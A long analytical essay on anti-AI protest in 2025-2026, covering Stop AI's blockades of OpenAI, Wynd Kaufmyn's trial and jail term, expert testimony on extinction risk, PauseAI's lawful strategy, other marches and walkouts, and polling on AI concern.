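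On November 21, 2025, Kirchner failed to appear at a court hearing, and Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. The same day, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after the police warned that Kirchner might be dangerous, although members of Stop AI said they knew of no specific threat. He had disappeared from his home and was still missing in early December, by which time the other man Ellen had named as ready for repeated arrest was in jail.

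The episode could only hurt a strategy that relies on a reputation for nonviolence, because peaceful critics of AI are "easy to conflate" with violent ones, as the extremism researcher Mauro Lubrano later told Goldman. Stop AI condemned violence and had warned the authorities and the AI companies.

Stop AI spent the following months regrouping. Kaufmyn told Morgan that members of Extinction Rebellion were mentoring the group on how to look after its own people. Its last public event of 2025 was a vigil at City Hall, where members prayed for the safety of everyone, including the employees of AI companies.

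### A blocked door and an abstract danger

Another reader complained that Ellen's post explained at length why extinction was nearly certain but left readers to work out what disruptive protest would achieve. Ellen agreed, but said he had no time to write a fuller case. He could only point to examples where civil disobedience had worked, such as Just Stop Oil and the 1963 children's march in Birmingham, and compare Stop AI's situation with them.

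One important difference is how well the act fits the grievance. When Black students sat down at whites-only lunch counters in 1960, they broke the rule they were protesting, so anyone who saw a photograph could understand the injustice. In Birmingham, the police made the injustice even clearer by turning dogs and fire hoses on the marchers.

Stop AI objects to AGI, not to trespass law. A photograph of its members in front of OpenAI shows people sitting by a door, but not why an AI might kill anyone. The police response did not reveal the danger either, since moving people a few feet to a sidewalk looks reasonable whether or not AI is safe. The protesters therefore depend on reporters to explain how the blockade relates to the danger. In February 2025 the group made that harder to explain by combining its demand for a ban on AGI with demands about Balaji's death.

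Indirect civil disobedience means breaking one law to protest against something else, and many philosophers accept it. Opponents of AGI have little choice but to protest this way, because they object that the law permits companies to build AGI, which leaves them no law against building it to disobey. Some indirect protests fit their cause better than others. Blockading offices on a working day at least obstructs the work the protesters object to, while blockading closed offices is only symbolic.

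Defenders reply that the act is meant to show how seriously the protesters take the danger. Ellen wrote that his colleagues' willingness to be arrested repeatedly showed "we are that serious about stopping AI development". People tend to discount a warning from someone who goes on living as usual. Reichstadter left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign. Kaufmyn asked members of the public what they would do if they shared her beliefs.

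The protesters' willingness to be arrested is a good reply to anyone who suspects them of exaggerating for effect. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks they are sincere but wrong, because people have gone to jail for all sorts of mistaken beliefs. When a computer scientist accepts arrest over AI, it is slightly stronger evidence of the danger than when someone with no technical background does, though Kaufmyn's long teaching career did not make her an expert on extinction.

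Kaufmyn told KQED that she was not afraid to go to jail if it would benefit humanity. If protesters want to show that they are willing to make sacrifices, repeating even a brief blockade has a purpose, because each return to the door puts them at greater risk. But a citation on a Saturday afternoon is a small sacrifice, and most people never heard about it.

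## The trial and jailing of Wynd Kaufmyn, 2026

Stop AI wanted to explain to a jury why its members had blocked OpenAI's doors, and Wynd Kaufmyn was the first of them to stand trial in San Francisco. In June 2026 the jury convicted her on all four charges, although a leading AI researcher had testified for the defense. She went to jail in August, expecting to serve seven days, and the jail term got far more attention than the trial.

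### What the jury heard

The San Francisco District Attorney had a simple case, which relied on the locked door and Kaufmyn's refusal to move to the sidewalk. ynet's Israeli report *הראשונה בעולם* ("First in the World", 2026) adds that she did not really deny what she had done.

Kaufmyn faced four misdemeanor charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The prosecutors' account describes nothing resembling a riot, but the Penal Code section used for the last charge also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after a warning to leave. An unlawful assembly can be as few as two people meeting to do something unlawful.

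The defense called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He was about the best witness Stop AI could have found, because jurors could not easily dismiss him as fringe. Neither the prosecutors nor Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported what he told the jury.

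Kaufmyn also wanted the jurors to hear from Sam Altman. A court quashed her subpoena to him in December, but she told Gazetteer SF before the trial that her legal team hoped to reissue it if the judge allowed a necessity defense. Nothing suggests that Altman testified.

### Whether the jurors could consider necessity

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, intended to plead necessity, but Kaufmyn knew the judge might not allow it. She guessed the trial would take about ten days with that defense and less without it.

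It is unclear how Judge Michael Begert ruled, because neither the prosecutors nor Gazetteer SF reported his decision. ynet wrote that the jury was not persuaded that the fear of AI justified breaking the law, which would mean the jurors considered the question. But ynet was relying on American and British reports, and its wording may only be a loose description of the conviction.

Russell's appearance is better evidence that Begert allowed the defense. Russell is an AI researcher, and the court didn't need his expertise to decide whether a defendant sat in front of a door, so his testimony must have been relevant to something else. But a judge can hear a defendant's evidence and then withdraw the defense it was meant to support, as happened at the HSBC trial in London.

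Russell may also have testified to help show that Kaufmyn honestly thought necessity made the blockade lawful. She could try to show this because the April appeal ruling in Wayne Hsiung's case applied to one of her charges. Russell's testimony could have helped if she knew of his warnings before the protest. But the same ruling made the ordinary necessity defense harder to use for a planned protest, and Stop AI had advertised this one online and its members had brought a chain.

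If Begert did let the jurors consider necessity, they rejected it after hearing Russell testify, and the next defendant is unlikely to find a better expert. A juror could have believed everything Russell said about AI and still doubted that chaining the doors of a closed office on a Saturday made anyone safer, or that Kaufmyn had no lawful way to act.

If Begert kept the defense from the jurors, we can't learn from the verdict whether ordinary people think the danger could excuse a blockade. Kaufmyn could appeal his ruling, but Stop AI would still not have had the trial it asked for.

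### The verdict and the sentence

San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced the conviction on June 9 and said the jury had rejected the notion that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". A chained door could trap people in a fire, but her office did not describe anyone who had been in danger. The trial prosecutor, Michael Foley, praised the jurors for staying "focused on the facts of the case and the governing law". Neither mentioned Russell or the risks of AI.

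Kaufmyn said she was surprised that the jurors had convicted her on every count after hearing Russell. "It really made me disappointed in humans," she told supporters outside City Hall. She seems to have expected good evidence of the danger to be enough for an acquittal, but the danger is only one part of what a defendant pleading necessity has to prove.

The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail. Mishaan explained that this would mean serving seven, because each day in custody counts as two. Kaufmyn also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She had faced up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days.

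According to Mishaan, Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues". Gazetteer SF did not report Begert's reasoning, but he probably dismissed the charge because the statute exempts activities protected by the federal or state constitution. The dismissal may help other protesters who face this charge, whatever their cause, but Kaufmyn still had three convictions.

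The court also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. This is farther than the police had asked her to move in 2025 and rules out the piece of sidewalk they had offered, so she would have to protest from across the street. Mishaan planned to challenge the order.

Kaufmyn's sentence does not look like special treatment for opponents of AI. On August 21, a San Francisco judge also gave jail time and fines to the seven people convicted of blocking the Golden Gate Bridge (Kafton, 2026, *Golden Gate Bridge protesters receive their sentence*).

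### Publicity from trial to jail

Stop AI made its case most fully at a press conference before the trial, but only Gazetteer SF sent a reporter. Kaufmyn cited Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI was "lights out for all of us". David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, said AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads" and urged people to take nonviolent action immediately.

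Coverage of the verdict was little better. *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026), a short item from the regional news service Local News Matters, relied on the prosecutors' announcement, so readers learned about the trial from the prosecution, which had no reason to explain why Kaufmyn had blocked the door.

Interest grew when she reported to jail on Friday, August 14. *At 69, she’s the first person jailed for protesting AI* (Shugerman, 2026) covered the story for The San Francisco Standard that day. The Guardian followed on August 16, according to the references in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI* (Khan, 2026), a human rights group's statement condemning the sentence. By August 18 the story had also appeared on ynet, in IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026), and in *First person jailed for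 protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) from the Middle Eastern news site Al Bawaba. On August 19 Kaufmyn spoke from the county jail to the American news program Democracy Now! in *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*.

| Stage | Turnout | Known coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Press conference before the trial | About 20 | Gazetteer SF |
| Verdict, announced June 9 | No count | Local News Matters |
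| Press conference after sentencing | About 20 | Gazetteer SF |
| Jail, from August 14 | No count | The San Francisco Standard, The Guardian, Democracy Now!, IBTimes UK, Al Bawaba, ynet |

The list probably misses some local reports, but the difference is too large for missed reports to explain. Roger Hallam of Extinction Rebellion had predicted that a long prison sentence would make national news. Kaufmyn's sentence was very short, yet it made international news.

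Some of the increase may have had little to do with jail, because AI was a bigger political story in August than in the spring. Khan notes that Senator Bernie Sanders had just urged OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development, and that more than 13,000 researchers and technology workers had called for international coordination to slow it down. Editors already running such stories had more reason to want one about a protester.

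Kaufmyn's age and character also made her a good subject. Shugerman's article opens on Kaufmyn's 69th birthday, the day before she surrendered, as she alters an old pair of jeans and buys doughnuts for her send-off. Readers are more likely to finish an article about a cheerful retired teacher going to jail than one about a misdemeanor trial. The article can make them like her without telling them much about AI, and their liking her is useful to a group that most people know little about.

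### Was she the first?

KQED reported that Guido Reichstadter was in the county jail in December 2025 for allegedly violating his stay-away order, so Kaufmyn was not the first AI protester to be held in jail. Most reports in August nevertheless described her as the first person jailed for protesting AI, usually with the qualifier "believed to be."

The claim is easier to defend if it refers to punishment. Reichstadter was in custody before any trial, whereas Kaufmyn had been convicted by a jury and sentenced. She may well be the first person to serve a jail sentence for a protest against the development of AI. Al Bawaba called her case the first conviction of any kind for anti-AI activity, which would be much harder to establish.

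Being the first gave editors in several countries a reason to cover Kaufmyn's seven-day jail term. The strategy depends on repetition, however, and if Stop AI sends a second member to jail for a week, it will need another reason to get coverage in The Guardian. Extinction Rebellion had a similar problem with its second wave of mass arrests.

### How much of the argument got through

In her statement from jail, Kaufmyn began by telling Democracy Now! that she had been protesting a race toward "AI systems that will eventually take control and, ultimately, may kill all of us". She then listed harms that she said AI was already causing: Israel's use of AI to find targets in Gaza, surveillance, "a fascist state", lost jobs, suicides, homicides and mass shootings.

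She did not explain why an AI would take control or how it might kill people, which few people could do in about a minute over a bad phone line. But she used some of that time to say that technology executives do not care about anyone else because they expect to be "uploaded and made immortal". To someone new to the subject, this probably sounds stranger than the danger itself, and it can lead to an argument about the executives' private beliefs.

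The program's written introduction quoted her on surveillance, fascism, jobs and violence but left out her warning about losing control. Anyone who read only the introduction would think she had gone to jail over present harms. Stop AI's longer list of issues gives more people a reason to sympathize, but it also lets an editor leave out extinction and still quote her accurately.

The presenters spent much more time on extinction in the rest of the segment. They introduced Connor Leahy, who runs the American branch of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers on AI risks. He explained that engineers train AI systems on data rather than writing them line by line, and that they don't understand much of what goes on inside them. He said companies want to build systems that can outcompete people at every task, and that such systems could be copied by the million. Once AI is as good at AI research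 as the best engineers, it could design its own successors.

This is the argument Stop AI had hoped to make through a trial, and Leahy made it to a national audience. Kaufmyn's imprisonment gave Democracy Now! an occasion to discuss it, but the program could have interviewed Leahy anyway, especially since he had testified before Congress. He told viewers that the main obstacle was awareness and recommended that they contact their lawmakers.

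The news site ynet explained that Stop AI fears humanity is heading toward a technology that nobody knows how to control, while Al Bawaba quoted Kaufmyn's complaint that chief executives "know the dangers" without telling readers what the dangers were. Al Bawaba's photograph was of a different protest, in which other opponents of AI chanted outside a federal courthouse in Oakland, where Elon Musk was suing OpenAI.

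Kaufmyn's supporters have called her the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk", according to Khan. The comparison makes her public support look small. Thousands of people in Montgomery stopped riding the buses for more than a year after Parks's arrest, while about 20 people came to hear about Kaufmyn's sentence.

### The same expert in Oakland

Russell had already appeared as an expert witness that spring in *Musk v. Altman*, a case with a much larger audience. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its first years. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable mission by turning it into a moneymaking company, and he wanted both men removed from their posts. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay OpenAI's nonprofit foundation as much as $150 billion.

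The trial began in late April 2026. On April 30, before the jury came in, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that Russell could not discuss extinction or catastrophe, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, protested that these were scientifically accepted risks and that "we all could die because of AI". The judge accepted that AI carried risks, but said this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

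Russell testified the following Monday. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* describes him as the only expert Musk's side called to address AI technology directly. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that he charged $5,000 an hour and told the jurors about discrimination, job losses, misinformation, and users whose attachment to chatbots had led to psychosis. He also warned that the first company to develop AGI would gain a large and growing advantage. eWeek noted that none of this testimony could show on its own that OpenAI had broken a specific promise.

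### Why the judge kept extinction out

A federal court admits evidence only if it makes some fact that matters to the case more or less likely. A judge can exclude even relevant evidence if the risk of confusing the jurors, prejudicing them or wasting time substantially outweighs its value. These rules help explain the judge's decision, which looks perverse if one assumes that a court should hear first about whatever matters most.

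The jurors in Oakland had to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission and whether Musk had sued in time. If Russell had convinced them that AI would kill everyone by 2040, that would not have helped them determine what Altman promised in 2015 or when Musk found out that the company was changing. But it might have made them want to punish OpenAI for putting them in danger.

The jurors did not need an expert to tell them how likely extinction was. Molo could fairly argue that the danger explained why anyone had wanted a nonprofit, but Musk's fear could explain his decision whether or not the fear was justified, and he could describe it himself.

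If a judge allows a necessity defense, the danger is one of the things the jury must assess, so expert testimony about it becomes relevant. Evidence on human extinction may therefore be admissible in a misdemeanor trial over a locked door even when it is not in a $150 billion lawsuit.

This is an advantage of Stop AI's strategy, because protesters who plead necessity give a court a legal reason to hear about extinction. But the judge can still refuse to hear testimony about it, and reporters may not cover the testimony if it is allowed. Gonzalez Rogers had an audience in mind when she said she did not want the issue exploited in her courtroom "for the world to see", whereas Russell's testimony in San Francisco went almost unreported.

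### How the subject came up anyway

When asked why he helped found OpenAI, Musk told the jurors that AI might cure every disease and make everyone wealthy, "but it could also kill everyone". He also testified that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year, according to SecurityWeek.

Musk had a conflict of interest in warning about these risks. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out to the lawyers that, despite the risks, he was building a company "in the exact same space", the AI developer xAI. Kaufmyn had no such conflict and had accepted jail for her beliefs, but she had far less access to the press.

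The judge's order also made news. NTD built a report around the exchange, which took place while the jurors were out of the room. Its readers learned that a leading expert had wanted to discuss extinction, and what Molo would have asked him to explain.

The lawsuit also made public Russell's pretrial testimony of December 2, 2025. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* brought it to readers outside charity law. Russell said that people would accept an annual extinction risk closer to 1 in 100 million, comparable to the background risk from asteroids and similar events. He saw nothing in the statements of AI executives and other experts to suggest the risk was anywhere near that low.

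A 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years is about 1 percent a year, roughly a million times Russell's limit. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance over the same period would be about a thousand times too high. Russell's argument therefore works even if extinction is unlikely, which makes it much easier to defend than Stop AI's claim that extinction is more than 99 percent certain. One can object that people accept larger risks from technologies that benefit them, while asteroids offer no benefits.

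On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge immediately adopted it and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The result therefore didn't settle anything about the danger of AI, or even whether OpenAI had kept its promises. The verdict still made national television news, including PBS's *Jury throws out Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but most of the story was about Musk and Altman, both rich men, and the missed deadline.

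As the lawyers spoke to reporters that day, about half a dozen protesters waved anti-AI posters behind them. Ruwitch's coverage mentioned the protesters in one sentence. They got that mention without breaking the law or waiting more than a year for a trial of their own, but it left little room for their argument.

### Toward City Hall

At the press conference after her sentencing, Kaufmyn said Stop AI was turning its attention from AI executives to legislators. The group had already begun demonstrating outside City Hall because, she told Gazetteer SF, "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She said the change began before the court ordered her to stay away from OpenAI, so the order was not the only reason for it.

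San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, cannot impose the permanent international ban that Stop AI wants. It could hinder AI companies inside the city or pass a resolution asking the state and federal governments to act. Berkeley took on a global danger in 1986 when it declared itself a nuclear-free zone and restricted its dealings with companies that worked on nuclear weapons, but the weapons programs continued elsewhere. OpenAI could likewise move its work out of San Francisco.

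Lobbying the supervisors could complicate another necessity defense, because a prosecutor could cite it as evidence that the group had a legal alternative to blocking doors. If the supervisors refused to act, a defendant could cite the refusal in response, though Hsiung's many complaints to officials did not help him.

A small group is more likely to be heard by a local legislature than to bring out 12 million people. Kaufmyn also knows the board's president, Rafael Mandelman, who sat on the governing board of City College when she was a teacher and labor organizer there. He once came to her divorce party. She said she hopes to persuade all the supervisors, especially him.

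## AI protests that did not depend on a trial

While Stop AI's members waited for a jury trial, other opponents of AI fasted outside company offices, marched past company offices, occupied a lobby and walked out of classes. Most broke no law, and none needed a court to make their argument public. The largest of these protests drew several times as many people as the 75 who had signed up for Stop AI's best-documented blockade.

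### Fasting at the door

In 2025 a handful of people in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against superintelligence. Guido Reichstadter, who had just left Stop AI, fasted outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London. He asked the company to promise to stop building more powerful models if its main rivals did the same, but it made no such promise while he was there.

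Trazzi had been to a small, short PauseAI demonstration and thought a company could easily ignore such protests. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* he says the way to put pressure on a company is "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". Stop AI's founders reasoned similarly, but a fast is legal. It is harder on the protester than a citation on a Saturday afternoon, and because it doesn't lead to a trial, no judge can rule the protester's reasons irrelevant.

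Few people can attempt a fast, and nobody can keep one up for long. Trazzi named Mohandas Gandhi as his inspiration, but Gandhi thought a fast should not be used to force concessions from an opponent. He thought it should appeal to people who already cared about the person fasting, and it isn't obvious that the people at an AI company do.

### Three offices and a lobby

On July 11, 2026, a month after the jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, hundreds of people met outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and walked to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) includes a photograph of them behind a banner reading "STOP THE AI RACE", which is also the name of a group that organizes protests in the city. Another banner read "PAUSE AI". The marchers did not have to risk a criminal record to take part, and by visiting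 three competitors in one afternoon they showed that they objected to the race itself, which is hard to show by blocking one company's door.

The next large protest, on Monday, August 10, did involve arrests. More than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office, with a banner that said "Stop Stealing Our Future" and signs that said "OpenAI bought my Senator". After two hours, police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. The organizers, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI campaign QuitGPT, described the occupation as one of many protests in more than 20 states that month urging politicians to "Dump Big Tech".

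Raya Gupta, one of the student organizers, said that those arrested "chose to risk arrest". But the students seem to have relied on the occupation itself to convey their message, and they would have had trouble getting the jury trial that Stop AI wanted. Unlawful entry in Washington carries at most 180 days in jail, and defendants facing so short a sentence generally have no right to a jury.

The occupation also suited its message better than Stop AI's blockades suited theirs. On a working day, students who believed OpenAI was buying influence went to the building where it lobbies. They had some grounds for this belief, because Transformer reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favor the industry. The signs were easy to understand from a photograph. But they were about money in politics,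 and Gupta's statement was about jobs, drinking water and elections. Neither was about human extinction, Stop AI's central fear.

### Freeze AI Now

Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions launched the nonprofit Irreplaceable in August 2026, and it organized the most widespread protest of the year. On October 20, people rallied in 50 American cities and campuses to demand new laws from Congress and a freeze on AI development, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

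Some of the rallies were very small. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at one state college. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that organizers expected students from seven universities to gather outside the State House. Nobody seems to have published a national total. If the 50 places averaged 50 people, 2,500 would have taken part, or fewer than one American in 100,000.

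Still, the October rally in San Francisco made the news with two dozen people, while Stop AI's press conferences, which were about the same size, had drawn very little coverage. The obvious difference is that the rally was part of a national event, which gave local newsrooms a reason to cover the protest in their own area.

Some students at San Diego State University also called on their university system, California State University, to cancel its three-year, $39 million contract with OpenAI (Hyson, 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*). The system could do this without waiting for Congress or China, though it would not do much to slow AI development.

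Two London marches followed. PauseAI's supporters walked from the BBC to Downing Street on November 21. Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026) put the crowd in the hundreds, while Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) put it at around 1,000. On December 5, hundreds marched behind giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The organizers were Extinction Rebellion, which in 2019 had wanted enough arrests to fill London's cells, and Pull The Plug, whose *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed surveillance, misinformation and data centers among its reasons for marching.

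| Date | Protest | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Hunger strikes outside AI companies | A handful | Companies should stop the race to superintelligence |
| July 11, 2026 | March past three companies, San Francisco | Hundreds | End the race |
| August 10, 2026 | Occupation of OpenAI's lobby, Washington | More than 30, of whom police arrested 13 | Politicians should drop Big Tech |
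| September 17, 2026 | "Stop the AI Race" rally, San Francisco | About two dozen | End the race |
| October 20, 2026 | "Freeze AI Now", 50 cities and campuses | No total; two dozen at OpenAI | National freeze and new laws |
| November 21, 2026 | PauseAI march, London | Hundreds, or about 1,000 | Pause on advanced AI |
| December 5, 2026 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug, London | Hundreds | Regulation and democratic control |

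Nothing suggests that any company changed its plans because of these protests, but some people in power did move closer to the protesters' position. On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

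### PauseAI's case for obeying the law

PauseAI, which Stop AI's founders had left over its ban on lawbreaking, wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most powerful models. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes two ways this could happen. Governments could sign a treaty, as they did to ban blinding laser weapons. The halt could also come through the supply chain for AI chips, because nearly all of them depend on three companies. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC makes them, and ASML builds the machines TSMC uses. PauseAI's volunteers therefore lobby politicians and companies as well as protesting.

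Two PauseAI leaders, da Rui and Fournes, explain the strategy at length in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They think many politicians already find the argument convincing but would suffer politically for acting on it. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told them that she agreed but needed more public support. They see PauseAI's job as supplying voters whom politicians can see and count.

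That is why it wants its protests to look ordinary. Da Rui and Fournes rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress politicians by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A sit-in shows great commitment, but it can make a movement less respectable and put off many potential members. Da Rui and Fournes compare a cautious politician to someone choosing a restaurant for a date, who picks a crowded one because nobody will blame them if the meal is bad. A movement known for arrests would look riskier to support.

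They also fear guilt by association. They list "violent or illegal factions" attaching themselves to their movement as one way it could fail, and they think the damage would be catastrophic unless PauseAI reacted quickly. But the safeguards they describe all concern violence, and they don't explain why a peaceful sit-in would do comparable harm. The research on the radical flank effect doesn't settle whether it would.

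Da Rui and Fournes's own model of a movement leaves room for lawbreakers. It comes from the activist Bill Moyer, who thought that a lasting movement needs "rebels" to force an issue onto the agenda, as well as organizers and reformers. They also credit radical activists with widening the range of acceptable opinion. Their argument that PauseAI should obey the law is therefore good, but their argument that everyone else should is much weaker.

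PauseAI has shown some growth. It had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and had groups in more than 15 countries. About 60 people joined its protest against Google DeepMind in mid-2025, 300 came to a London protest in the first half of 2026, and as many as 1,000 came that November. If the highest estimate is right, attendance doubled roughly every four months. But three protests are too few to establish a trend, and the lower estimate for November would mean slower growth.

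### The case that lawful protests are too easy to ignore

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US says its protests are often tiny because people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". PauseAI answers that even a small protest can get very good coverage because the subject is relatively new. Stop AI's blockades benefit from this too, but the advantage will shrink for both groups as the novelty wears off.

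Trazzi's complaint is harder to answer, because a company knows that a lawful march will be over by evening, and the marchers put no pressure on it to stop its work. But Stop AI's blockades added little pressure either. PauseAI does not need its marches to pressure the company, so long as politicians notice them. The two sides disagree partly because they are trying to influence different people.

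The writer Anton Leicht objects to both approaches. Transformer quotes him as arguing that a popular movement would muddle the policy debate and associate serious organizations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Lawful marches carry that risk too, especially when they bring together people with very different complaints. Yet PauseAI's account of its meeting with Bricmont suggests that expert advice alone may not be enough.

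### What the polls show

Polls taken since the 2023 one that Stop AI cited also find majorities on its side, but their questions differ, so they cannot show whether support for a ban has grown. In October 2026, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Most Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said "too quickly". About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many wanted the government to protect workers. But people who think AI is moving too fast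 do not necessarily want to ban it, and half of those polled also wanted the government to promote innovation.

Poll results on extinction from AI depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a 2023 poll, 76 percent of voters believed that AI "could eventually" threaten humanity's existence. When YouGov asked 20,810 adults that year how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. In a later YouGov poll, this concern was higher than in March 2025. But when The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, only 27 percent thought extinction from AI was likely.

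That last poll is the most useful for judging Stop AI's prospects, because it also asked people about their priorities. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that just 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI off their list. Subtracting that quarter from the 27 percent who thought extinction was likely leaves about 2 percent who expected extinction and made AI a priority.

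Among voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone, only about one in 14 put it in their top two issues, barely more than the one in 17 among all voters. Rounding makes these ratios approximate, but believing in the danger evidently did very little to make people treat it as urgent. Two percent of America's roughly 174 million registered voters is about 3.5 million people. If they all protested on the same day, Stop AI would still have less than a third of the 12 million it wants.

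People may give such answers because they feel helpless, or because they expect extinction to come long after the next election. Or they may have said "likely" without thinking hard. Whatever the reason, a protest that only persuades more people of the danger may not produce many more protesters.

Pollsters found the same order of priorities just before the November 2026 elections. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, and Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, both reported that voters ranked the economy first. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

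Americans react more strongly to dangers closer to home. EconoTimes also cites a poll in which 72 percent opposed an AI data center in their community. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found growing worry about job losses. In March 2026, 64 percent told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54 percent a year earlier. In another YouGov survey, on technology in general, 79 percent were concerned about its effects on children's development, but only 41 percent about the chance that a technology would end the human race.

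PauseAI wants to keep the issue from becoming partisan, but there are signs that this will be difficult. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. But Labow reports that 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, so neither has yet become the party people trust on the issue.

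### Testing the message

No one seems to have published an experiment on how the public reacts to a blockade of an AI company. The closest evidence comes from the climate and animal rights studies and some research on messages about extinction.

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI. Headlines about extinction made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more. This is mildly good news for Stop AI, because it suggests that warnings about extinction do not distract people from other complaints about AI. But reading a headline is very different from watching protesters block a door, and people who become more concerned are not necessarily willing to act.

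Social Change Lab, the group behind the Just Stop Oil surveys, also turned to AI in 2025 but did not test a protest. In a report that Transformer quotes, its researchers complained that most AI safety advocacy had been "insider-focused" and cut off from public energy, and argued that social movements might suit such a fast-changing technology. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, thought the many groups worried about AI might cooperate if they met regularly and agreed on one goal.

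*Where is the AI safety movement?*, written by the same organization and published by Waging Nonviolence, lists five things a movement needs: a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, resources, and a political system open to change. In 2025 the researchers thought AI's risks were still too abstract for most people, who were enjoying their chatbots. They expected any trigger to be something terrible, such as a fatal medical error, sudden mass unemployment, or a data breach affecting millions. They argued that such an event strengthens existing movements, so activists have to organize beforehand.

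### Did the arrests start it?

No organizer of the larger 2026 protests appears to have credited Stop AI's arrests. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organizations, not including Stop AI. Its chosen precedent is the nuclear freeze rally of June 12, 1982, when about a million people filled Central Park in New York. That campaign also involved disruption. Two days after the rally, police arrested more than 1,600 people for blockading the United Nations missions of the nuclear powers.

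The students in Washington did not need Stop AI's example to occupy a building either. The Sunrise Movement had become famous in 2018 with a sit-in at the office of Nancy Pelosi, soon to be speaker of the House. In 2025 its members protested outside Sam Altman's home.

The one visible link between Kaufmyn's trial and the October walkout is David Krueger, who spoke at the press conference before the trial and whose nonprofit, Evitable, was a partner in the walkout. His involvement does not show that the arrests brought anyone new into the movement, since he had been warning about AI for years.

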